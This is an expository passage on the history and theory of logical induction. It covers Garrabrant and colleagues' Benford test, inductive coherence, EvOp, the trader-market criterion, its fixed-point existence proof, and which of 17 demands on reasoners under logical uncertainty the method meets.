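The mathematician then assumes no more than coherence requires. For example, if exactly one of three equally long sentences is true, each gets probability 1/3. The method suits computation because the coherence rules on a finite set of sentences are linear equations and the quantity has a single peak, which standard numerical methods can find.

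In this simple form, it still treats short sentences oddly. Suppose that S contains only ten cases and their negations, that the probabilities of the ten cases must average 0.9, and that one case is two bits shorter than the others and so has four times the weight. The maximum then gives the short case 0.65 and each of the others 0.93. A weighted formula pulls the probabilities of the heaviest sentences most strongly towards 1/2, so it is biased in the same direction as Demski's process.

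The participants thought it more promising to change the information. Instead of "90% of the cases are true", the reasoner would learn "a case drawn at random with weights μ is true with probability 0.9". Such draws mostly pick short cases, so the exceptions could no longer be concentrated among them. But the language has no symbol for μ, so the participants would have had to add one, with extra coherence rules for it. Hahn described none of these ideas as complete.

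Christiano developed the approach in a 2014 report, *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*. According to the abstract MIRI published, the report gives a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to first-order sentences and updating them. Christiano saw the main difficulty as relaxing logical consistency enough for a limited reasoner while still allowing useful inferences and correct updating. The report also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations. If a thousand calculators all display 91 for 7 × 13, arithmetic explains why they agree, so the displays are evidence about arithmetic.

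In January 2015 MIRI released a survey by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, which concluded that no satisfactory theory yet existed. They wanted to describe a reasoner that knows a programming language and a program but not the program's output. Suppose the program searches all proofs of up to a billion symbols for a proof that P is not equal to NP. It will either find one or not, and one of these outcomes is logically impossible, but we don't know which. A theory needs a rule for dividing probability between them.

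### Asking harder and harder questions

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had come to the problem separately. *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, his account, begins in 2013 with a prior chosen to score as well as possible when an adversary picks the model. If PA leaves A undecided, for instance, a probability of 0.7 has a worst-case logarithmic score of −1.74, while 1/2 scores −1 in every case. Garrabrant described this to Demski, who belonged to the same local discussion group and was almost the only other person working on the question. They abandoned the prior in 2014 because some observations could drastically lower the probabilities of other sentences.

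They visited MIRI in August 2014 and discussed what probability to give to a very late digit of π. Any program that searches through all proofs will eventually get that digit right, so its final answer doesn't show how good its earlier guesses were. Garrabrant's solution, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reproduces, was to increase the difficulty of the questions faster than the time the program has to answer them. At step n, we might give the program 2<sup>n</sup> units of time and ask about a digit far beyond any it can compute in that time. We then check whether its probabilities approach 1/10 as n grows.

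Garrabrant's standard example uses first digits. By Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in many natural collections begin with 1, about 18% with 2 and about 5% with 9. This is a theorem for the powers of 3. Multiplying by 3 adds 0.477… to a number's base-10 logarithm, and the fractional parts of these logarithms spread evenly between 0 and 1. A power of 3 begins with 1 exactly when the fractional part of its logarithm is below log<sub>10</sub> 2, or about 0.301.

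Some powers of 3 are so large that nobody can compute their first digit. One is 3 ↑↑↑ 3, a tower of more than 7.6 trillion 3s, and each further arrow gives a vastly larger number. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a program passes the Benford test if the probability it assigns within a fixed time limit to "the first digit of 3 ↑…↑ 3 is 1" approaches 0.301 as the number of arrows grows. Nobody has proved that this sequence follows Benford's law, but any sequence that does and grows fast enough could be used instead.

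A programmer could pass by typing 0.301 into the program, so the paper also defines a general test. It concerns sets of sentences that axiomatic set theory settles one way or the other, and that a program can recognise within the time limit. Such a set is an irreducible pattern with probability p if no fast program can pick out a part of it where the frequency of truth is noticeably different. More exactly, if a program of K bits selects sentences from the set, the share of true ones among the first m selected must stay within

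c × K × √(log log m) / √m

of p, for some constant c. A sequence of real coin tosses would stay within these limits. Sentences that alternate between true and false would not, because a short program can select every other one. To pass the general test, a program's probabilities must approach p on every irreducible pattern.

It took Garrabrant's group about six months of failures to find an algorithm that passes, in March 2015. Garrabrant (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, describes one attempt modelled on Solomonoff's method and calls its failure surprising. The algorithm that works deals with sentence number N as follows:

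1. Take a candidate probability P.
2. Let each short program Y that selects N raise an objection, by pointing to the other sentences it selects.
3. Answer each objection with a short program X that also selects N. The answer is good if, among the sentences that both programs select and whose truth is already known, the share of true ones is close to P.
4. Output the candidate for which the hardest objection has the best answer.

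Suppose N belongs to an irreducible pattern Z with probability 0.3. The candidate 0.3 survives because Z answers every objection, since about 30% of the sentences are true in whatever part of Z an objection selects. The candidate 0.5 fails when the objection is Z, because every answer then selects a part of Z, and the share of true sentences there approaches 0.3. This gives "similar claims" the definite meaning it lacked in the earlier discussion of frequencies. A class of claims is a good guide if it is simple to describe and no fast program can split it into parts with different shares of true sentences.

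The method does not make its probabilities coherent, even in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues call this its main drawback. Their theorem covers only sentences in irreducible patterns. For other sentences, the algorithm may give A and not-A probabilities that don't add up to 1. Garrabrant noticed in 2015 that the probability of a single sentence did not obviously converge as the program got more time.

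### Forecasters who get lucky

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, treat frequencies as a machine learning problem. A learner sees the results of small computations and predicts those of larger ones, using a list of forecasters whose records it can compare. This is difficult because answers arrive later and later, so forecasters make many predictions before anyone can check them.

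For example, suppose the first prediction is about one coin flip, the next 10 are all about a second flip, the next 100 about a third and the next 1,000 about a fourth. Forecasters learn the result of each flip only after making all their predictions about it. Under squared error, a sensible forecaster who always gives heads a probability of 0.5 loses 0.25 per prediction, while a gambler who always gives heads a probability of 1 loses either 0 or 1.

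| Coins so far | Sensible forecaster's total loss | Gambler's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tails, tails, heads | 27.75 | 11 |
| Tails, tails, heads, tails | 277.75 | 1,011 |

The leading forecaster keeps changing, because each new coin counts for more than all the earlier ones together. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor prove that if the list includes one forecaster who always predicts heads and another who always predicts tails, no learner in this setting can make its average disadvantage against the best forecaster shrink to 0.

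Their algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a sparse selection of predictions, each made after the answer to the previous one has arrived, so each coin counts once. After tails, tails and heads, the gambler has a total loss of 2 and the sensible forecaster 0.75, and this gap keeps growing over many coins. They prove that if a forecaster on the list makes the best possible predictions on some subsequence of questions, EvOp's predictions on that subsequence approach that forecaster's.

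The theorem assumes that chance produces the answers, whereas computations are deterministic. Garrabrant and colleagues argued that it should carry over to computations that look random to every fast forecaster, but they had no satisfactory definition of looking random in this sense. Their bounds on how long EvOp takes to learn are also extremely weak. They saw no reason to expect EvOp's probabilities for "this program outputs 1" and "this program does not output 1" to add up to roughly 1, since it learns from track records and has no rule linking the two sentences.

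### Respecting relations before proving them

*Inductive Coherence* (2016) deals with such links between sentences. A program whose probabilities are coherent in the limit may give a theorem any probability at all until it finds a proof. Garrabrant wanted a stronger requirement, and defined one at a MIRI summer programme in July 2015. It uses sequences of sentences that a program can write down quickly, meaning that the nth sentence appears after a number of steps polynomial in n. Write M<sub>n</sub>(A) for the probability that the reasoner gives A at stage n. The reasoner is inductively coherent if:

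1. M<sub>n</sub> of a contradiction approaches 0.
2. If each sentence in a quick sequence provably implies the next, M<sub>n</sub> of the nth sentence converges.
3. If three quick sequences are such that, for every n, it is provable that exactly one of their nth sentences is true, the three probabilities at stage n add up to a total that approaches 1.

Most of what follows from these conditions depends on the third. Suppose a fast program lists theorems with enormously long proofs, and each theorem is grouped with one sentence from each of two sequences of contradictions. It is then provable that exactly one sentence in each triple is true. The contradictions' probabilities approach 0, so the theorems' probabilities must approach 1. The reasoner therefore comes to trust the list when it may still be far from proving the theorems on it. The same condition implies that if each program in a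 sequence provably outputs a number, the probabilities of "the nth program outputs an odd number" and "the nth program outputs an even number" add up to nearly 1 when n is large.

Coherence in the limit also follows, because a program can quickly write down the same sentence forever. If A and B exclude each other, the three constant sequences A, B and "neither A nor B" satisfy the third condition, which gives the rule for adding probabilities. The definition limits how many stages the reasoner needs, but not the work at each stage, which may be exponential or worse.

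When Garrabrant posted the definition, under the name "uniform coherence", it was not known whether any program could satisfy it. A later post in the series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* credits the answer mainly to Fallenstein, who modified Demski's prior to draw random programs instead of random sentences. Each program prints a list of sentences, and the process accepts the whole list if it is consistent with the sentences already accepted.

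At stage n, the approximation draws 2<sup>n</sup> programs and runs each for 2<sup>n</sup> steps. A 20-bit program that prints only theorems has about a one in a million chance of being drawn each time, so at stage 30, with about a billion draws, it comes up about a thousand times. A theorem cannot contradict any consistent set of sentences the process has accepted, so the process accepts the program's list, including theorems it has not proved.

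Drawing lists has an advantage over drawing single sentences even after the process has accepted a mistaken claim. Suppose a program T prints only tautologies, but the process has accepted "T prints at least one false sentence". If PA cannot refute this claim, the claim is true in some non-standard model of PA, where the false sentence appears after an infinite number of steps. *Why the Modified Demski Prior Is Better than the Original* explains that the process can still draw T later and accept every sentence that T really prints.

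The modified prior may still assign probabilities that don't match observed frequencies. The paper's example is the 10<sup>100</sup>th decimal digit of π. There is no reason to expect an inductively coherent reasoner to give a probability of 1/10 to this digit being 7, because all three conditions concern what is provable, and no proof links the digit to the proportion of 7s among earlier digits.

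Demski had found a more specific weakness. Suppose a sequence of sentences is true 30% of the time, with no further pattern, and we add each answer to the axioms as we learn it. Programs that guess every answer quickly drop out, since a single mistake makes them inconsistent with the axioms. After 1,000 answers, even programs that guess with the right frequency keep only about 2<sup>−881</sup> of their original weight. A program that outputs nothing until answer 1,001 has made no mistakes, and it needs only a few extra bits to specify the number 1,001. These programs therefore come to dominate, and their first guesses need not match the 30% frequency.

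In the follow-up post *Modified Demski Prior Problem*, Demski corrected the argument. If we do a Bayesian update on the answers, the problem disappears, because other programs have to fill in what the silent ones leave out, and those programs lose weight for their mistakes as usual. But the digits of π follow from the axioms, and a reasoner learns them by deduction, which is more like adding axioms than making observations. The weakness therefore seems likely to matter for mathematical sentences, though Demski did not prove that it does.

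### Gamblers with finite wealth

In 2016, MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* presented inductive coherence and EvOp as solutions to separate halves of the problem. Neither method seemed to help with the other half, and the announcement left open whether one algorithm could do both. According to Garrabrant, MIRI already knew the answer when the two papers appeared in April. The group spent about six months tidying the theory and for much of that time was unsure whether to publish it.

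In February 2016, Garrabrant thought of treating the probabilities a reasoner announces each day as market prices. Imaginary gamblers with finite starting wealth see the prices and bet whenever they like, and the reasoner must set prices so that no gambler can make unlimited gains. The Benford test and coherence in the limit are special cases of this requirement, because some gambler can exploit any reasoner who fails either one.

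For the Benford test, suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "the first digit is 1" at 0.20 for one huge number after another. A gambler can spend 5% of their wealth on a ticket for each of these sentences, waiting for each ticket to be settled before buying the next. About 30% of the tickets pay out, so the gambler's wealth typically grows almost sevenfold with every hundred tickets.

If the prices of A and not-A both settle at 0.60, they are incoherent, and a gambler can repeatedly sell a ticket on each and gain 0.20 every time. If the price of A instead keeps moving between 0.40 and 0.60, the gambler can buy at 0.40 and sell at 0.60.

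The same day, Jessica Taylor, who also worked at MIRI, suggested that they consider only gamblers whose bets change continuously with the prices. By the end of the day, she and Garrabrant had shown that some market withstands all such gamblers, and that any market that does so passes the Benford test and is coherent in the limit.

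## What is logical induction and how does it work?

Garrabrant and Taylor worked out the theory of this market with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch and Nate Soares. Their definition of logical induction, published in September 2016, uses a program that releases theorems day by day, a reasoner that sets prices for sentences, and programs that bet at those prices.

### Theorems, worlds and prices

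A deductive process is a program that releases a finite number of sentences each day and never withdraws any. In the main example, the sentences released by day n are all the theorems of Peano arithmetic (PA) with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. The reasoner should assign good probabilities to sentences long before the process releases them.

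A world is any way of marking every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it marks everything released so far as true and respects "not", "and" and "or". Equations and sentences that begin with "every" or "some" count as atoms. Until the process releases "1 + 1 = 2", a plausible world can mark it false. A plausible world can also mark "every lamp is lit" true and "*a* is lit" false until the process releases "if every lamp is lit, then *a* is lit".

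This notion of possibility is crude, but a program can apply it to any finite collection of sentences by trying every combination of true and false, whereas no program can decide in general which sentences are consistent with PA. Plausible worlds resemble Hacking's personally possible states, except that "worked out" is now defined exactly, as whatever follows by truth tables from the released sentences.

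Each day, the reasoner gives every sentence a price, a fraction between 0 and 1. A price of 0.75 means the reasoner thinks the sentence is 75% likely to be true and will both buy and sell shares in it at that price. Shares pay out like the tickets in the earlier betting examples, and traders can buy any number of them, including fractions of one.

We can picture the prices as a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Filling in the cells separates what the reasoner has worked out from what it could work out. Most people know at once that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count the 1s if the sum has fourteen of them.

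### Traders

A trader is a program that writes an order for each day. The order lists finitely many sentences, each with a formula that uses the prices up to and including that day to calculate how many shares to buy. A negative result means selling. Besides prices, the formulas can use rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and division by a quantity that is at least 1. These operations are all continuous, so a small change in the prices makes only a small change in the order. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to write the order for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³.

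One trader in the paper compares the price of a sentence A with the price of "not not A". It buys shares of the cheaper sentence and sells the same number of shares of the more expensive one, where the number of shares equals the difference between the prices. If the prices are 0.40 and 0.55, it buys 0.15 shares at 0.40 and sells 0.15 shares at 0.55. The payouts cancel in every plausible world, so the trader gains 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. It doesn't need to know whether A is true or what A means.

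The formulas have to be continuous because some sentences are about the prices themselves. Let L be the sentence "the price of L on day 100 is below 0.5". A trader that could switch abruptly could make the reasoner lose at every price by buying one share if the price is below 0.5 and selling one otherwise. If the price is below 0.5, L is true, and the trader has paid less than 0.5 for a share worth 1. If the price is 0.5 or more, L is false, and the trader has sold a worthless share for at least 0.5.

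A continuous trader must move gradually from buying to selling. It might buy one share at any price up to 0.49, sell one at any price from 0.51, and order 50 − 100*p* shares at a price *p* in between. At 0.5 the order is 0, so the reasoner loses nothing by choosing that price. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as giving traders only finite-precision access to prices. The restriction limits traders little in other cases, because the programmer can make the changeover as narrow as they like.

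### When a trader exploits the market

To judge a trader, we add up the cash it has paid and received, then value its shares in each plausible world. In a world where the sentence is true, a share it holds is worth 1 and a share it has sold is a debt of 1. For example, a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.90, and sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 0.05 and one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 0.98. It pays a net 2.47.

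| "1 + 1 = 2" | Goldbach's conjecture | Shares less debts | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0.53 |
| True | False | 4 | 1.53 |
| False | True | −3 − 1 = −4 | −6.47 |
| False | False | −3 | −5.47 |

Once the process releases "1 + 1 = 2", the last two rows drop out, and the trader has a gain in every remaining world.

A trader exploits the market if its net worths, taken over all days n and all worlds plausible on day n, have a lower bound but no upper bound. In symbols, if T<sub>i</sub> is the trade it makes on day i and W(…) is the value of a set of trades in world W, the set

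{W(T<sub>1</sub> + … + T<sub>n</sub>) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is plausible on day n}

is bounded below and unbounded above.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.50 forever, the process releases the sentence on day 10, and a trader buys one share every day. On day 9 the trader's net worth is −4.50 in the worst plausible worlds, where the sentence is false. On day 10 the release rules out those worlds, and the trader's net worth is +5 in all the others. From then on the trader gains 0.50 a day, so it exploits the market.

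The lower bound excludes traders that win only by taking ever larger risks. If the price of A keeps moving between 0.40 and 0.60, a trader could buy 10 shares at 0.40 and sell them at 0.60, then do the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. It profits on every batch, but its worst possible net worth is −4 during the first batch, −38 during the second and −378 during the third. Because these possible losses keep growing without limit, it doesn't exploit the market. A trader that never holds more than one share gains only 0.20 each time, but it does exploit the market, because its total profit grows without limit while its net worth never falls below −0.40.

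The absence of an upper bound requires a gain in only some plausible world each day, so the process need not ever settle the sentences involved. For example, PA proves "G, or PA is inconsistent", where G is Gödel's sentence, but it proves neither half. A trader that buys ten shares of the first half at 0.20 and ten of the second at 0.30 pays 5. Once the process has released the whole sentence, those shares are worth at least 10 in every plausible world.

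A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor over the given deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits it. The main theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is that for every deductive process there is a program whose prices meet the criterion. So there is a logical inductor for PA, and for any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list.

### From the Dutch book to efficient bookmakers

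Under the classical Dutch book argument, a price of 0.10 for "the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is 7" is irrational, however hard it is to find the bets that would guarantee a loss. Hacking, and later Eells in 1990, called for a weaker test. In 2013 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that questions about logical uncertainty involve computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Garrabrant and colleagues credit these arguments and consider only bookmakers that a polynomial-time program can imitate.

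Limiting the bookmaker's time would not be enough by itself, because an efficient trader can have the 87,653rd digit written into its program and bet on it from the first day. The criterion therefore also allows finite losses. The reasoner can price the digit at 0.10 for a while and lose a finite sum, as long as it doesn't do so forever. It fails only if a trader can keep profiting without end, whether by betting on one digit after another or on the same digit repeatedly. Yuan calls logical induction a weak "no Dutch book" condition. An efficient bookmaker cannot make arbitrarily large gains without accepting arbitrarily large risks.

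Limiting traders to polynomial time is mostly a convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit, such as time proportional to n², would give less capable inductors that run faster.

### Two claims that cannot both be true

Suppose a program runs for a very long time on each input and then outputs one number. "It outputs 0 on input 7" and "it outputs 1 on input 7" cannot both be true. If their prices are 0.7 and 0.6, a trader can sell one share of each for a total of 1.30.

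| World | Trader owes | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| The output is 0 | 1 | +0.30 |
| The output is 1 | 1 | +0.30 |
| The output is something else | 0 | +1.30 |
| Both claims are true | 2 | −0.70 |

The last row describes an impossible world, but it remains plausible until the deductive process releases "the two claims are not both true". That sentence has a fairly short proof, because we can know that a program gives only one output without running it. But a proof of what the output is could be too long for anyone to write down.

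Now suppose that the reasoner makes the same mistake every day, with a new input each time. A trader can exploit this by selling one overpriced pair and waiting until the process releases the "not both" sentence for that pair before selling another. Selling every pair immediately could fail, because if the "not both" sentences came out later and later, unsettled sales would pile up and the trader's worst plausible net worth would fall without limit. The trader spends a limited time each day checking for the sentence it needs, so it may find it late, but it eventually does. After m settled pairs, its net worth is at least 0.30m − 0.70 in every plausible world, even with another pair outstanding. Its net worth therefore never falls below −0.70 and grows without limit as more pairs settle, so the trader exploits the market.

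The trader must also be continuous, so it might start selling when the two prices total more than 1.1 and reach a full share of each at 1.2. Other traders do the same with thresholds arbitrarily close to 1. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep overpricing such pairs. For any margin, such as 0.01, there is a day after which each new pair's prices total at most 1.01 on the day the trader first considers it, even though no one has run the program by then and the trader never does. If the process can also prove that the output is always 0 or 1, traders that buy both claims will correct totals below 1 in the same way.

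### Prices at which one trader cannot gain

The proof that such a market exists is constructive and begins with a single trader. The trader's order for the day is a formula that gives its trades at any set of prices, so the reasoner can, before setting prices, calculate how the trader would respond to them. The reasoner then looks for prices at which the trader gains nothing.

One rule for adjusting prices adds to each sentence's price the number of its shares that the trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell. If the result is above 1 or below 0, the rule replaces it with 1 or 0. For example, the trader might calculate how much the total price of the two claims exceeds 1 and sell that many shares of each. At prices of 0.7 and 0.6, it sells 0.3 of a share of each, so the rule changes the prices to 0.4 and 0.3. These total less than 1, so the trader orders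 nothing and the rule leaves the prices unchanged.

Repeating the rule doesn't always lead to such a point. If a trader orders 10 × (0.5 − *p*) shares at price *p*, the rule takes 0.45 to 0.95, then to 0, and then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. But it leaves 0.5 unchanged, and such a point always exists. With k sentences in the order, the possible prices form a k-dimensional cube. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Kakutani's theorem extends, guarantees that a continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged.

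At the fixed point, the trader cannot gain from any sentence in any world:

- If it orders nothing, it gains nothing.
- If it buys, the price must be 1, since otherwise the rule would have raised it. The share is worth at most 1.
- If it sells, the price must be 0, since otherwise the rule would have lowered it. The trader receives nothing and may owe 1.

The exact fixed point may not consist of fractions, so the program looks for prices close to it. On day n, it goes through all lists of fractional prices for the sentences in the order. It stops at the first list that limits the trader's gain to at most 1/2<sup>n</sup> under every combination of true and false. The search always ends because the formulas are continuous, so any list close enough to the fixed point passes. Every sentence outside the order gets price 0. Over all days, the trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

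So far the reasoner has needed no mathematical knowledge. It withstands this one trader in every world, including absurd ones, because it can read the trader's order in advance.

### Budgets

To keep any efficient trader from exploiting its prices, the reasoner combines all such traders into one and sets prices that the combined trader can't exploit. Each trader first gets a budget of *b*, because otherwise one trader's unlimited losses could offset another's unlimited gains. If an order could take the trader's net worth below −*b* in some plausible world, the budget rule shrinks the order until it can't. If the trader's net worth has already reached −*b* in a world that was plausible at the time, the rule cancels all its later orders.

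The budget rule can stop a trader that was right. The trader that bought "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 every day had a worst net worth of −4.50 just before the process released the sentence. With a budget of 4, it would have run out on day 8, two days before the release. With a budget of 5, the rule never affects it. The construction therefore includes every trader with every whole-number budget. By definition, a trader that exploits the market has some limit to its losses, so at least one of its budgets is large enough.

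The budget rule is the only part of the algorithm that uses the deductive process, and it is enough to make prices follow the theorems. If another trader sells a share of "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 every day, it loses 0.50 a day in any world where the sentence is true. After day 10 these are the only plausible worlds, so a budget of *b* lasts 2*b* days. The buyer with a budget of 5 can keep trading, so before long there are almost no sellers left, and the buyer can gain unless the price is close to 1.

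The algorithm doesn't use the meanings of the sentences. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, we could replace each atom with a serial number, so that the process released only statements such as "#92305 or #19666 is true". The prices would still come to reflect arithmetic.

### One trader made of all the others

The merged trader needs a list of all efficient traders. No program can tell in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial. Each program runs for only as many steps as its polynomial allows, and an empty order replaces its output if it has not produced a proper order by then. Every entry is therefore efficient, and every efficient trader is somewhere on the list. Gaifman and Snir had patched faulty programs in a similar way, but without a time limit.

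Entry number *k* joins on day *k*, and its version with budget *b* has weight 1/2<sup>*k*+*b*</sup>. The weights add up to 1. No version can lose more than its budget, so the merged trader can lose at most 2, the sum of *b*/2<sup>*k*+*b*</sup> over all *k* and *b*. If one version gains *X*, the merged trader gains at least *X*/2<sup>*k*+*b*</sup> − 2. So if any efficient trader has unlimited gains and limited losses, the merged trader does too.

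There are infinitely many budgets, but on any given day all the sufficiently large ones have no effect. The program can add up their weights and treat them as one. It then repeats three steps every day:

1. Write the merged trader's order for day n, using the earlier prices to apply the budgets.
2. Search for prices at which this order gains at most 1/2<sup>n</sup> in every world.
3. Announce those prices and go on to day n + 1.

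The merged trader gains less than 1 over all time, so it does not exploit the market. Therefore no efficient trader does, which proves the theorem. Oscar Cunningham, commenting on Yuan's post, calls the merged trader a "super-bookie" and notes that it is computable, but not efficiently.

The same inequality limits how much any trader can win. The trader that sells overpriced pairs never loses more than 0.70, so a budget of 1 is enough. If it is third on the list, its weight is 1/16. The merged trader gains less than 1 and at least X/16 − 2, where X is this trader's winnings, so X is less than 48. At 0.30 a pair, the reasoner can make this mistake about 160 times before it has to stop. If the trader is hundredth on the list, the same calculation allows about 2.5 × 10<sup>31</sup> mistakes. Other traders may correct the prices sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a lower limit.

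### Earlier learning by markets

Garrabrant and colleagues say that their method strongly resembles work by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, who in 2012 studied prediction markets made up of "Kelly bettors", who stake the share of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run, given their own probabilities. Suppose two of them have $100 each and give an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. Their bets balance at a price of 0.6, the average of their probabilities weighted by wealth. If the event happens, their wealth becomes 100 × 0.8/0.6, or about $133, and 100 × 0.4/0.6, or about $67. Bayes' theorem would give the same proportions to two hypotheses that started out equally likely, so the market learns by moving money to whoever predicted well.

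Logical induction extends this idea to every sentence of a formal language. It also draws on Solomonoff's weighted list of programs. Each of Solomonoff's programs must predict the whole sequence, and each Kelly bettor needs a probability for the event, but a trader can specialize in comparing A with "not not A". Garrabrant and colleagues think the method works partly because each trader can correct one kind of error without predicting anything else. This also explains how the market can respect so many logical relations at once, although no single trader tracks more than a few.

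### Running time

The reasoner, unlike the traders, does not have to be efficient. Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for their algorithm, which they call underspecified because it depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and searches through the fractions. They optimised the construction for clear proofs, and it searches for prices by brute force. If an order mentions 50 sentences, the algorithm may have to check each candidate list of prices against 2<sup>50</sup> (about 10<sup>15</sup>) combinations of true and false.

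Some of this slowness is unavoidable. Suppose a market could calculate its day-n prices in polynomial time. An efficient trader could then run the same calculation before placing its order. For each day n, take a sentence like L that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.5. The trader would buy if the price was below 0.5, sell otherwise, and gain at least 0.5 on each bet. Its order would be a fixed number, so the continuity requirement would not rule it out. If the trader kept only one such bet open at a time, it would exploit the market. Every logical inductor must therefore take longer to set its prices than the traders take to write their orders.

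Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long a market takes to compute each day's prices and how many days its prices take to settle, but they leave the details open. They do prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. Such a program would let us decide whether any sentence is a theorem. We would search for a proof of the sentence and, at the same time, for a day on which its price is still too low after the program's deadline for some margin. If the sentence is a theorem, only the first search succeeds, because its price is always within the margin after the deadline. If it is not a theorem, its price settles somewhere below 1, so the second search succeeds for a small enough margin. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems in a theory as strong as PA.

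## Which of the old demands does logical induction meet?

Garrabrant and colleagues listed 17 demands that earlier writers had made on anyone who reasons about mathematics with limited time. They designed their algorithm to meet only two of them. A program must be able to calculate the probabilities (demand 1), and no efficient bookmaker may make unlimited gains at limited risk (demand 12). They then proved that demands 2 to 11 follow from these two.

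| Demand | Met? | In what sense |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A program can calculate the probabilities | Yes | It calculates each day's prices exactly but can only approach their limits |
| 2. Coherence in the limit | Yes | Every price settles, and the settled prices obey the coherence rules |
| 3. Approximate coherence before then | Yes | For relations that a fast program can list, with errors that shrink to 0 |
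| 4. Probabilities that match frequencies | Yes | For sentences that no efficient method can sort into likelier and less likely |
| 5. Calibration | Yes | Wherever the share of true sentences settles |
| 6. Non-dogmatism | Yes | For settled prices; on a single day a price may be 0 or 1 |
| 7. Non-dogmatism about whole theories | Yes | For consistent theories whose axioms a program can list |
| 8. Predicting as well as Solomonoff's method | Yes | In the limit, up to a constant factor |
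| 9. Approximately Bayesian conditional probabilities | Yes | Conditional prices form another logical inductor |
| 10. Accurate beliefs about its own beliefs | Yes | Up to a margin that shrinks to 0 |
| 11. Trust in its later beliefs | Yes | With an exception for some self-referential sentences |
| 12. No efficient Dutch book | Yes | By definition |
| 13. Approaching certainty about a law as its instances accumulate | No | Demands 1 and 2 rule it out |
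| 14. Efficiency | No | The algorithm is far too slow to use |
| 15. Choosing what to think about | No | Nobody can direct it to a question |
| 16. Sensible answers about impossible suppositions | Unclear | No theorem covers them |
| 17. Credit for old evidence | Unclear | Only in a weak sense |

### Prices that settle

Every price must eventually settle, because otherwise a trader could profit without limit by repeatedly buying at, say, 0.40 and selling at 0.60, while never holding more than one share. The settled prices must also be coherent, because otherwise a trader could copy the bookie in the Dutch book argument. Once the deductive process has released the sentences that link the bets, such as "not both A and B", the trader could place the same bets every day and make the same sure gain each time.

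The settled prices therefore form a probability distribution over the complete theories that extend Peano arithmetic (PA). They are limit-computable, because a program can approach them by calculating each day's prices in turn. Demski's prior already had both features. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel object that such probabilities still fall short of their gold standard, a prior that a program can calculate. The best reply relies on the theorems about the price of the nth sentence on day n, which a program can calculate in a finite time.

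### Ahead of the proofs

Suppose a fast program writes down one theorem a day, and the deductive process needs 1 day to prove the first, 10 days for the second, 100 for the third and so on. The price of the nth theorem on day n still approaches 1. If these prices kept falling below 0.95, a trader could repeatedly buy a share and wait for the process to prove that theorem before buying another. The trader would never risk more than 1 and would gain at least 0.05 a round.

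Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who verified enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the rest. Pairing theorem n with day n is arbitrary. A fast program can also list the even-numbered and odd-numbered theorems separately, so the market eventually has to price two more theorems accurately each day. By the same argument, it has to price theorem n² accurately by day n.

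The market also learns relations between sentences whose truth it cannot yet determine. Suppose a fast program lists groups of seven sentences, and PA proves that exactly three in each group are true, but finding out which three takes an enormous calculation. The seven prices then come to total about 3. If nothing distinguishes the sentences, each might have a price of about 0.43. If the process refutes one of them, the other six must still total about 3, so their average price rises to about 0.50.

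### Digits of π, and calibration

The digits of π require a different theorem, because a fast program can write down the sentence "this digit is 7" for each position but cannot determine which of these sentences are theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues use positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows too fast for anyone to calculate the digits in time. They call a sequence of sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true sentences approaches p in every infinite subsequence that can be selected efficiently, even when the selection depends on the market's own prices. For such a sequence, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p.

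The proof uses a trader's purchases as the selection. If p is 0.10 and the price keeps dropping to 0.08, a trader can buy at 0.08 and keep at most one unsettled share at a time. This selection is efficient, so 10% of the shares pay out, and the trader gains an average of 0.02 per share. For π, the conclusion depends on the unproved assumption that the digits at these positions are hard to predict.

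A reasoner is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the sentences to which it assigns a probability of about 0.80 turn out to be true. Even sensible probabilities can fail this test if sentences come in ever larger blocks and all the sentences in a block have the same truth value. A probability of 0.50 may be right for every sentence, but if blocks of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sentences turn out false, false, true and false, 90% of the sentences so far are true after the third block and only 9% after the fourth.

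By the calibration theorem, if the share of true sentences among those priced near 0.80 settles, it settles near 0.80. If it never settles, it still keeps returning to about 0.80.

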